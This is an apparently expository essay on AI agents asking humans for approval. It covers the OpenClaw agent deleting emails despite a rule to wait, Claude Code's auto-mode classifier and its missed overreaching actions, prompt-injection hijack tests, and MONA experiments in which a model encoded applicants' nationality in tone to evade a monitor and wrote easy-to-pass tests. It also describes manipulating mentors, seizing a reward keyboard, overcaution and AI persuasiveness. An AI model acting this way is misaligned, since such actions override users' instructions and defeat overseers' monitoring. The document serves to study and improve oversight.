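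She was not certain of this. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. CoClaw, a community site about OpenClaw, notes that the product's documentation does not independently confirm that compaction was the cause. Compaction is still a plausible explanation, because a short version of a huge inbox has to omit almost everything, and the instruction was one sentence. Even if each compaction had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the instruction, the chance of it surviving ten would be only about 60 per cent.

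If Yue is right, a better measure of the agent's confidence would not have helped. The agent had a clear task and its context no longer contained an instruction to wait, so it had no reason to be unsure.

### Rules in the context and rules in the software

Yue's rule existed only as text in the model's context. Such a rule works only if the text is still there when the model is about to act, and the model recognizes that the rule applies and asks first. A rule enforced by the surrounding software doesn't depend on these conditions. The program that connects the agent to the email account could hold every deletion until the user presses a button, even if the instruction is no longer in the model's context. CoClaw says that OpenClaw's documentation describes an approval step of this kind, in which a plan waits for the user before any tools run, but nobody has established whether Yue's setup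 included it.

Her attempts to stop the agent differed in the same way. The messages she sent from her phone were more text for the model to act on, and it didn't act on them. Shutting down the programs worked because it didn't depend on how the model responded.

Afterwards the agent apologized and saved to its memory what it called a hard rule, to show the plan and get explicit approval before doing anything. A saved note may last longer than a message in a conversation, but the model still has to read and follow it, so this rule is no more strictly enforced than the first one.

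Software rules are cruder. A program that holds every deletion for approval also holds the deletion of spam, and it can't apply an instruction like "ask me before anything important" to a case its designers didn't list. These rules are best for actions that designers can identify in advance and that are hard to undo.

OpenAI used both kinds of rule in Operator, a web-browsing agent. The written instructions, quoted in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025), required the model to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase or a deletion, but not before intermediate steps like adding an item to a cart. On certain websites, such as email services, the software also paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

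### How often OpenAI's agents ask

OpenAI publishes the results of its safety tests in documents called system cards. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date.

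OpenAI then measured how often the finished agent asked for confirmation when it should have. It reported similar tests of later models in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | – | – | 92% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 100% | 98% | 94% |

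The tests may have changed between the cards, and OpenAI says that the 91 per cent is an underestimate, so the last column does not show a trend. The agents were most reliable where a mistake would do the most harm, which is where they should be, according to the calculation in the first section. But at the general rate of 94 per cent, an agent that takes 20 actions needing confirmation in a week has a 71 per cent chance of taking at least one without it, assuming the failures are independent.

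An agent could score 100 per cent on these tests by asking before every click, so OpenAI also tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for needless confirmation requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of models with and without a written policy on when to ask. The models worked in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions designed to cause mistakes. The policy cut the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra's overall rate of harmful outcomes fell from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. The policy probably made less difference to Astra because its training had already taught it to be careful with consequential actions.

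All these figures describe only the agent's behaviour, not how people respond. OpenAI says in the Operator card that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. If the agent asks 92 per cent of the time, people must catch about 98 per cent of the mistakes it shows them to achieve that reduction. Someone about to pay for the wrong shoes may well notice, but people who use programming agents seem to notice mistakes far less often.

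### Ninety-seven per cent approval

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which users become less attentive after approving many requests, most of them harmless.

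Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A high approval rate does not prove that users approve prompts without reading them. If 97 per cent of an agent's actions are fine, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 per cent of them. Researchers can only find out whether users are paying attention by showing them actions they ought to refuse.

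### The planted command

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, which took place in a test environment, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The commands never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model decides whether each action may go ahead.

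The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent. The testers refused 5 per cent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it caught. The numbers are small, but a person who clicks through prompts seems to be a poor backup, because people tend to miss the same commands that the check misses.

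Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In the first section's example, a prompt causes a loss of 2 and refusing a wrong action prevents a loss of 50. If the person refuses a share s of wrong actions, a prompt is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 0.04/s.

| Share of wrong actions the person stops | Ask when the chance of error exceeds |
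|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 17% | 24% |
| 13.6% | 29% |
| 5% | 80% |

An agent is rarely 80 per cent likely to be wrong about its next command. If the loss were a hundred times as large, the thresholds would be a hundredth of these, so even a badly distracted reviewer is worth consulting about a command that could be disastrous.

The 13.6 per cent rate may not hold for working programmers, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a scare. The drop over a session fits approval fatigue, but it may partly reflect differences between testers, since those who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts.

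Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it sells the product. It says that auto mode users at its business customers finish about 25 per cent more code changes. But even five times the testers' 13.6 per cent would be below the check's 89 per cent.

Anthropic's evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In addition, a model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out sessions that were never flagged.

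Another test provides little evidence about the check itself. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 720 times to hijack Claude models in auto mode by hiding malicious instructions in the material they read, and never succeeded. But the same kind of attack succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average with the safeguards off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

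### How the automated check decides

Auto mode lets tools that only read or search run without review, as well as edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later. Most other actions go to the classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

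The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first has flagged. In March, Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
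|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces needless blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but it more than doubles the misses. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent "the honest number". It is about 9 cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. These cases are also a better guide to everyday mistakes than the planted commands, which were meant to be clearly dangerous.

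In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A careful user would have an advantage over the classifier because she knows what she meant.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The software enforces this limit, so it doesn't depend on Claude remembering an instruction.

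Anthropic concluded in March that auto mode is substantially better for people who had turned the checks off, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. It warned that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Repairing human review or removing it

Auto mode began in March as an optional preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can't spread. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Large organizations and API customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, extending automated approval well beyond programmers. Users can still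 choose manual approval, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic presents the change as a fix. According to its evidence, most people were not usefully reviewing commands, and many had turned the prompts off. The classifier gives these users a check they effectively didn't have.

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, distinguishes choosing auto mode from getting it by default. He had moved all his own work to auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. A default, he points out, "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". But these people are probably also the ones who approve prompts without reading them, so prompts may not protect them much.

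The stronger objection concerns people who do read the prompts. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes the classifier as a second model that "reviews actions instead of you". A programmer who would have caught nearly every dangerous command now has less protection unless she changes the setting. She also sees less of what the agent is doing and may get worse at judging it, a risk that Parasuraman and colleagues raised about automation in general. None of Anthropic's tests measures this.

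Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that after the OpenClaw incident, Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California complained about "accountability laundering", in which companies blame an algorithm for what went wrong. When the classifier lets a harmful command through, no person has approved it. But when a user approves a command without reading it, the approval mainly shifts the blame to the user and doesn't make the command any safer.

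For most users, the change seems to fix the problem, at least for ordinary programming. But Anthropic compared its classifier with people answering a long stream of mostly pointless prompts. The study does not show how well the same people would do if they saw only a few important ones.

### Which prompts people read

Doctors and web users had the same problem long before language-model agents existed. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers on software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the alerts. Many of these overrides were justified, because the software often warned about combinations that were safe for the particular patient. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed dozens of alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

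People don't ignore every browser warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. They clicked through 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about website security certificates, which are often false alarms, but only a third of Firefox's. The two browsers' certificate warnings had different designs, so how a warning is presented probably matters as well as its subject.

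Claude Code's users also pay attention to some requests. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. A plan describes the whole task before work starts, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. To judge a single command, she may have to work out what it does and why the agent needs it. However, users probably reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent does not show that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

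This evidence suggests that people read prompts when there are few of them, when the warnings are usually right, and when they can tell what they are agreeing to. An automated check could help with the first two by choosing which actions to show. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous. In manual mode, the user sees 1,000 prompts, and 1 in 100 is for a dangerous action. With the classifier's error rates from March, she would see about 12, and two-thirds of them would be for dangerous actions. Even if she judged all 12 correctly, one or two dangerous actions would go ahead without a prompt.

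High-stakes changes need more than this, because the classifier may not flag them. Anthropic advises users to review these changes by hand, but a user has to leave auto mode first, and she may forget after weeks without prompts. Organizations can guard against this by adding rules to the settings for actions that auto mode must never approve, even at a user's request. She then has to switch modes or run the command herself.

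## The price of questions and of caution

Even a well-chosen question takes up someone's time. If one person supervises 50 agents and needs three minutes for each answer, she can give 20 answers an hour. Each agent can then ask at most one question every two and a half hours.

In practice the limit is lower, because questions don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before she turns to a question is 13.5 minutes at 18 questions an hour and 1.5 minutes at 10 an hour. Each question also delays the other agents, so designers could raise the penalty for asking when she is busy.

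### Sharing a few supervisors

When several agents need help at once, someone also has to decide which goes first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for robots that share one policy and learn from every correction. At each time step, a program gives every robot a priority score, and each free supervisor goes to the highest-ranked robot that no one is helping. Supervisors stay with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. A robot with a score of 0 gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

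The proposed ranking puts stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. However, stuck robots have to wait during an initial period, because a barely trained robot would soon fall over again. Supervisors do more good in that period by showing other robots what to do.

Hoque and colleagues measure success by the return on human effort:

(supervisors / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time),

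with human time in hundreds of steps. If 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 1,000 tasks and receive 20,000 steps of help, the return is 0.1 × 1,000/201, or about 0.5. But a fleet that completed only 100 tasks with 1,000 steps of help would score 0.9. Something similar happened in one experiment, where ranking robots by uncertainty alone had the best return early on because the robots hardly asked for help, although they also completed very few tasks.

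In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the proposed ranking had the highest return and the most completed tasks on all three tests (two kinds of walking, and handling a cube). Its return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. It was less clearly the best way to teach the robots. When the robots later worked with no help except resets, those that had received help at random completed 7,360 cube tasks, compared with 6,033 for the proposed ranking and 4,296 for an adapted version of ThriftyDAgger. On one of the walking tests, the proposed ranking beat random help by only 771 to 746.

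On both walking tests, 10 supervisors gave a better return than 1, 5, 25 or 50. A single supervisor spent all her time resetting robots, which fell over faster than she could pick them up.

These supervisors were programs that could switch between robots instantly. When two people supervised four robot arms pushing blocks, the proposed ranking was only slightly better than the others. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a robot can be unsure which push a person would choose and still not need help. They also describe earlier work by Swamy and others, in which a program watches a person supervise four robots, learns which one she would help, and then helps her supervise twelve.

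### Paying for answers that the agent can reuse

An answer is worth more if the agent can use it many times. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that earns a reward at every step but must pay to see it. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a trial comparing two cheap treatments, where doctors charge £5,000 per patient to evaluate whether the treatment worked. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good, and the people running the trial must decide whether to pay for another evaluation.

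That depends on how many patients are still to come. Suppose one more result would improve the choice of treatment by an average of £50 per later patient. With 1,000 patients to come, it is worth £50,000. With 80, it is worth £4,000, and the trial should stop paying. One of the rules that Krueger and colleagues propose sets the number of times to check each reward at

k × (rounds left) × (value per round of knowing the reward) / (price of seeing it),

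where k controls how eager the agent is to ask.

If the agent faces the same choice every time, the best plan is to ask questions for a while and then never again. If asking isn't worthwhile at one step, it can't become worthwhile at the next, because the agent has learned nothing new and has less time left to use the answer.

A fixed confidence threshold ignores how often an answer will be reused, so an agent with a limited number of questions can waste them. Suppose an agent can ask only one question. It is 60 per cent sure what to do in a situation that will come up once, and 99 per cent sure in another that will come up 100 times. If it is wrong about the recurring situation, it will be wrong every time. Asking about the single case prevents 0.4 errors on average, and asking about the recurring one prevents 1. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 95 per cent will ask about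 the single case. With the first section's payoffs, the threshold for asking falls from a 1 in 30 chance of error to 1 in 3,000 if the agent will use the answer 100 times and has no other way to discover its mistake.

An agent can be unsure about a reward and still gain nothing by asking about it. In an environment that Schulze and Evans call Late Fork, the agent walks down a long corridor before it reaches its only choice. The rewards in the corridor are the same whatever it chooses, so it should ask about rewards only at the fork. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and every later reward depends on it, so all of those rewards are worth asking about. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below a threshold would ask all the way down the corridor in Late Fork.

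The usual exploration methods fail here. An optimistic agent never asks, because it plans as if its estimates were correct, and an agent that already knew the rewards would have no reason to accept a penalty to see them. Posterior sampling, which Kosoy's agent uses, fails for the same reason.

Valuing one answer at a time doesn't work well, since a single result rarely changes which treatment looks best. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many answers it would take to change the agent's choice, and compare their total cost with the expected loss from keeping the treatment that currently looks best. If it would take eight answers and the expected loss is 30, the agent should pay when each answer costs 2 (16 in total) but not when each costs 50 (400 in total). In their tests, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different costs.

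### When an answer comes too late

An agent in the middle of a task has another reason to ask early: it may already have acted on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much this matters for language-model agents. They used 84 versions of tasks whose instructions lacked important information. The agents could not ask for it, but a simulated user sent it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the number of actions the model normally needed with full instructions. For comparison, agents also did the tasks with full instructions, and with incomplete instructions and no clarification.

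The missing information could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint or some background. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on software-tool tasks and on code-repair tasks.

| Information arrives | Goal, tools | Input, tools | Goal, code | Input, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
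| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On the tool tasks, information about the goal lost value fastest. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, and all three models chose the wrong file format. When the correction came after 10 per cent of the work, they produced the right format from the start. When it came halfway through, two of the three had to discard three to five actions. An agent can sometimes find its data by searching, so a late answer about an input may matter less.

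Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps its value until about halfway. This rests mainly on the code tasks, because on the tool tasks the information was only 3 points better than nothing by the 30 per cent mark. On the code tasks, telling the agent its goal after 90 per cent of the work still raised success from 46 to 71 per cent, and telling it a missing constraint raised success from 56 to 68 per cent. These results contradict their claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. The samples are small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model per column.

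In a separate test, agents doing simulated office work could decide for themselves whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider these points far too late for questions about goals. But on these office tasks, supplying the goal made no measurable difference at any point, because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. All three models are well behind the current ones.

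Sharing a supervisor makes it harder for an agent to time its questions well. Suppose an agent takes one action a minute, needs 20 actions, and asks its question at the start. If it keeps working during the 13.5-minute wait in the earlier example, it will be about two-thirds finished before the supervisor reads the question.

### Too pessimistic to act

An agent that can't get an answer in time can choose the safest-looking action instead, but caution has a price too. García and Fernández (2015), in a survey of safe reinforcement learning, list a method by Gaskett (2003) among those that judge actions by their worst outcomes. Gaskett's agent values each situation it might reach at

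(1 − β) × value of the best action there + β × value of the worst action there.

It plans as if, with probability β, someone will seize the controls and do the worst possible thing.

Suppose a path leads to a reward of 10 but passes k spots where a wrong step means a fall, worth −50. Staying at home is worth 0. The agent values the path at 60(1 − β)^k − 50 and sets out only if this is above 0.

| Pessimism β | Most spots the agent will pass |
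|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 |

The path is equally safe in every row. Because the imagined risk adds up with each spot, even a modest β rules out long journeys. This may help explain why, as Cohen and Hutter report, extreme pessimism did more harm than good in Gaskett's experiments.

An agent that took every unrefuted danger seriously could not choose any action. However often a kettle has boiled safely, the evidence doesn't rule out that it will explode next time, or that leaving it off will cause a disaster. Every option, including doing nothing, therefore has the same terrible worst case. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor in this situation, so extreme pessimism would lead it to overwhelm the mentor with questions.

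Designers can make the agent ignore unlikely dangers, but then it loses fewer opportunities at the risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose that, as far as the agent knows, each of 100 new actions has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If it tolerates that risk, it tries them all and has a 9.5 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe. If it doesn't, it gives up all 100, even though most or all of them are probably harmless. The agent needs evidence, or a mentor who knows which actions are dangerous, because changing its level of pessimism can't help it tell them apart.

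### Abstaining without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn*, by Sarah Liaw and Plaut, shows how much an agent can learn safely when it has nobody to ask for help. At each step the agent sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

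The policy is known to work on one typical input, and another input's distance from it measures how unfamiliar that input is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so committing on a slightly unfamiliar input can't be disastrous.

Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary, since an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough. But even with caution, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when every input in a run of T steps is a distance T away. A single commitment might then lose about as much as the agent could earn in the whole run, while always abstaining might forgo a reward of 1 at every step.

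Their algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the typical input and divides it into small cells. Outside the region, it always abstains. Inside, it commits in each cell until the results show that committing there is harmful. It is therefore pessimistic about unfamiliar inputs and optimistic about fairly familiar ones. For inputs with n dimensions, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its expected regret is at most of order

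(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first term covers mistakes inside the region, and the second covers opportunities missed outside it. Both grow more slowly than T.

The guarantee is weak in high dimensions. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. If we ignore constants, the first term alone falls below T only after about 25 million steps in one dimension, 10²⁰ in two, and 10³⁹⁰ in ten.

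The missed opportunities can also be considerable. In one simulation with 500,000 steps, about 1 input in 20 fell outside the trusted region, and the agent abstained on all of them even when committing was always right. When committing to distant inputs was harmful, a standard algorithm without this caution did terribly on the same distribution. The standard algorithm did well when distant inputs were rare, so caution was worth the missed opportunities only where the agent met such inputs.

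### Is overcaution a safety problem?

An overly strict safety check can make a system less safe if users respond by switching the check off. Suppose a strict check prevents 90 per cent of accidents but half of users disable it, while a milder check prevents 70 per cent and only a tenth disable it. Overall, the strict check prevents 45 per cent of accidents and the milder one 63 per cent. Many Claude Code users turned off permission prompts, which is some evidence that people behave this way, though they might tolerate a check that was usually right.

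Missed opportunities may be worth accepting to avoid permanent harm. Liaw and Plaut call the regret from abstaining on very unfamiliar inputs "the price of caution" and prove that it can be unavoidable. They also warn against excessive conservatism. If a right action gains 10 and a permanent harm loses 1 million, preventing one such harm justifies up to 100,000 needless refusals.

The case for tolerating overcaution is therefore strong when nobody can undo the harm and users can't easily remove the check. It is much weaker for everyday work with good backups, where needless refusals, such as some in AgentAbstain, may waste more than they save. It also depends on abstaining being safe, and a surgical robot could not safely stop halfway through an operation.

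## Mentors who are wrong, can be influenced, or know less than the agent

An agent that asks for help at the right moment still gets an answer only as good as its mentor can give. If a mentor makes the right choice on 99 per cent of critical steps, she gets through 100 such steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). An agent that copies her perfectly has no regret relative to her, but it has the same 37 per cent chance of avoiding an error.

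The agent could ask three mentors and follow the majority. If each is wrong on 1 per cent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03 per cent, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises to 97 per cent. But the agent then has to ask three times as many questions, and people with the same training tend to find the same cases hard. If all three are wrong about the same 1 per cent, the majority is no better than a single mentor.

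### Acting safely and recognizing danger

Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor won't cause it herself. She has to act safely, which is different from recognizing danger in someone else's plan. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person who watches the agent and steps in when something looks wrong may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it is so complicated that she would never have carried it out by accident.

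Suppose a plan does harm only if ten particular steps follow one another, and there are ten reasonable actions at each step. A mentor who doesn't know about this sequence and picks among the actions at random will complete it 1 time in 10 billion. But suppose an agent finds the sequence because it earns a high reward, and asks her permission for each step. Since every step looks reasonable, she will approve all ten unless she can see that together they cause harm.

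In cases like this, a mentor needs more insight to give permission safely than to make the decision herself. Letting her decide doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the agent could leave only the tenth step for her to decide.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. This result doesn't cover a dangerous action that a tired mentor would take even 1 time in 10,000. The precedent theorem does cover that action, but only until the mentor first takes it.

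### Learning from a mistaken or hostile mentor

Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, studied how a bad mentor affects an agent's beliefs. Their agent faces a bandit problem, in which it chooses repeatedly from the same actions and each choice affects only the immediate reward. It sees the mentor's results but not her actions. If it trusts her completely, it assumes that her results came from the best action and infers from them what the world must be like.

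For example, a medical agent might consider two possible worlds:

| | Treatment A cures | Treatment B cures |
|---|---|---|
| First world (the true one) | 80% | 40% |
| Second world | 20% | 40% |

The agent assumes that the mentor always gives the better treatment, so it expects 80 per cent of her patients to recover in the first world and 40 per cent in the second. If she mistakenly gives B to 30 per cent of them, 68 per cent recover. The first world still fits the results better, but the agent needs to observe almost three times as many patients to become equally sure of it.

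If she gives B to 60 per cent of patients, only 56 per cent recover, and the second world fits better. After 1,000 patients, the agent is almost certain to have settled on the wrong world. It then gives everyone B and never discovers the mistake, because B cures 40 per cent in both worlds. More data from the mentor makes the agent more accurate if she gives B to less than about 47 per cent of patients, but more confident in the wrong world if she gives it to more than that.

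Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a hostile mentor can exploit such a threshold to leave the agent "confidently wrong", with regret that grows in proportion to time. They simulated agents with 500 possible worlds and 50 actions. A mentor who made random mistakes slowed the agent down, and at worst her data was useless. A hostile mentor, who showed results from a world chosen to mislead, could make the agent do worse than it would with no data. This is probably because the hostile mentor's results all support the same wrong world, while random mistakes don't resemble any particular world. Honest mistakes that all go in one direction, as in the treatment example, can do the same damage.

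Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose that the agent should estimate the mentor's reliability while it learns about the world. In the example, a recovery rate of 56 per cent is then strong evidence against the second world, where no treatment cures more than 40 per cent, so the agent should conclude that it is in the first world with a careless mentor. In one test, the mentor took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. An agent that trusted her completely had high regret throughout, while one that modelled her reliability learned to rely on its own experience instead.

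This method assumes that the mentor's habits never change and that she can't invent results. It also needs a setting where the agent can safely learn from experience. Bandit problems contain no traps, so a wrong action has no lasting effect. But in Heaven or Hell, an agent could find out that its mentor had lied only by ending up in Hell.

### When the agent can influence the answer

In the proofs of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor's policy depends only on the current state, so she gives the same answer however the agent presents the question. Cohen and Hutter's mentor can react to the whole history, including the agent's actions, but their theorem compares the agent with the mentor as that history has shaped her. If the agent has led her into bad habits, the theorem only requires it to do as well as a mentor with those habits.

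An agent has a reason to influence its mentor if its reward depends on her answers. Plaut and colleagues' agents don't use rewards and only try to predict what the mentor would do, so they gain nothing by changing her mind. But suppose an agent is trained to win its mentor's approval. Its plan has an 80 per cent chance of working, and she approves such plans 80 per cent of the time. The agent could improve the plan, which would raise both figures to 85 per cent. The same effort spent rewriting the plan's description would leave its chance of working at 80 per cent but raise the chance of approval to 95 per cent, so training on approval favours the rewrite.

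Cohen and Hutter give an extreme example of this in an informal argument, where an agent seizes the keyboard people use to type in its reward. They add that keeping control of it permanently could plausibly require taking over all existing infrastructure. Pessimism is a possible defence, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid causing anything unprecedented.

This defence suits an event that either has or hasn't happened, like seizing a keyboard, but influence comes in degrees. Everything the agent shows the mentor affects her a little, so mild manipulation has many precedents, and an agent could increase it gradually without doing anything clearly new.

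### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove part of the incentive by changing how the agent learns. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to a high total of present and later rewards. MONA trains each action only on

reward for this step + mentor's estimate of how much this step will help later.

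The mentor makes her estimate without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to her in advance.

Suppose an agent can spend its first step flattering the mentor to win her trust. This lowers its reward for that step by 1 but raises each of her next 20 ratings by 0.5. Ordinary training encourages the flattery because it produces a net gain of 9, while MONA discourages it by counting only the loss of 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step.

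Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judge invented loan applications. They built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten version alone. A second copy of the model checked the rewritten version and penalized any mention of nationality.

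With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then rejected the English applicant. The second copy hardly detected this, and its penalties averaged below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

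In another experiment, the model wrote its own tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward in training, but its programs did better on tests it had not written.

The protection disappears if the mentor's estimate depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried rating each rewritten application by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking whether the decision was right. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the fixed copy used the hint to decide. A mentor who uses MONA therefore has to rate how good a step looks and ignore whether it worked, even though using results is the most obvious way to make her ratings more accurate.

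MONA also does not address influence within a single step. The agent still gains if it can make the mentor overrate its current action, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting it explain the action before she rates it may make this more likely. Anthropic deals with the same problem in Claude Code by hiding the agent's explanations from the model that reviews its actions. This is harder with a human mentor, who may need the explanation to understand the plan.

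### How persuasive AI systems are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI systems can change people's minds. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

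| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against AI held to human length and speed | 0.0 |

AI replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

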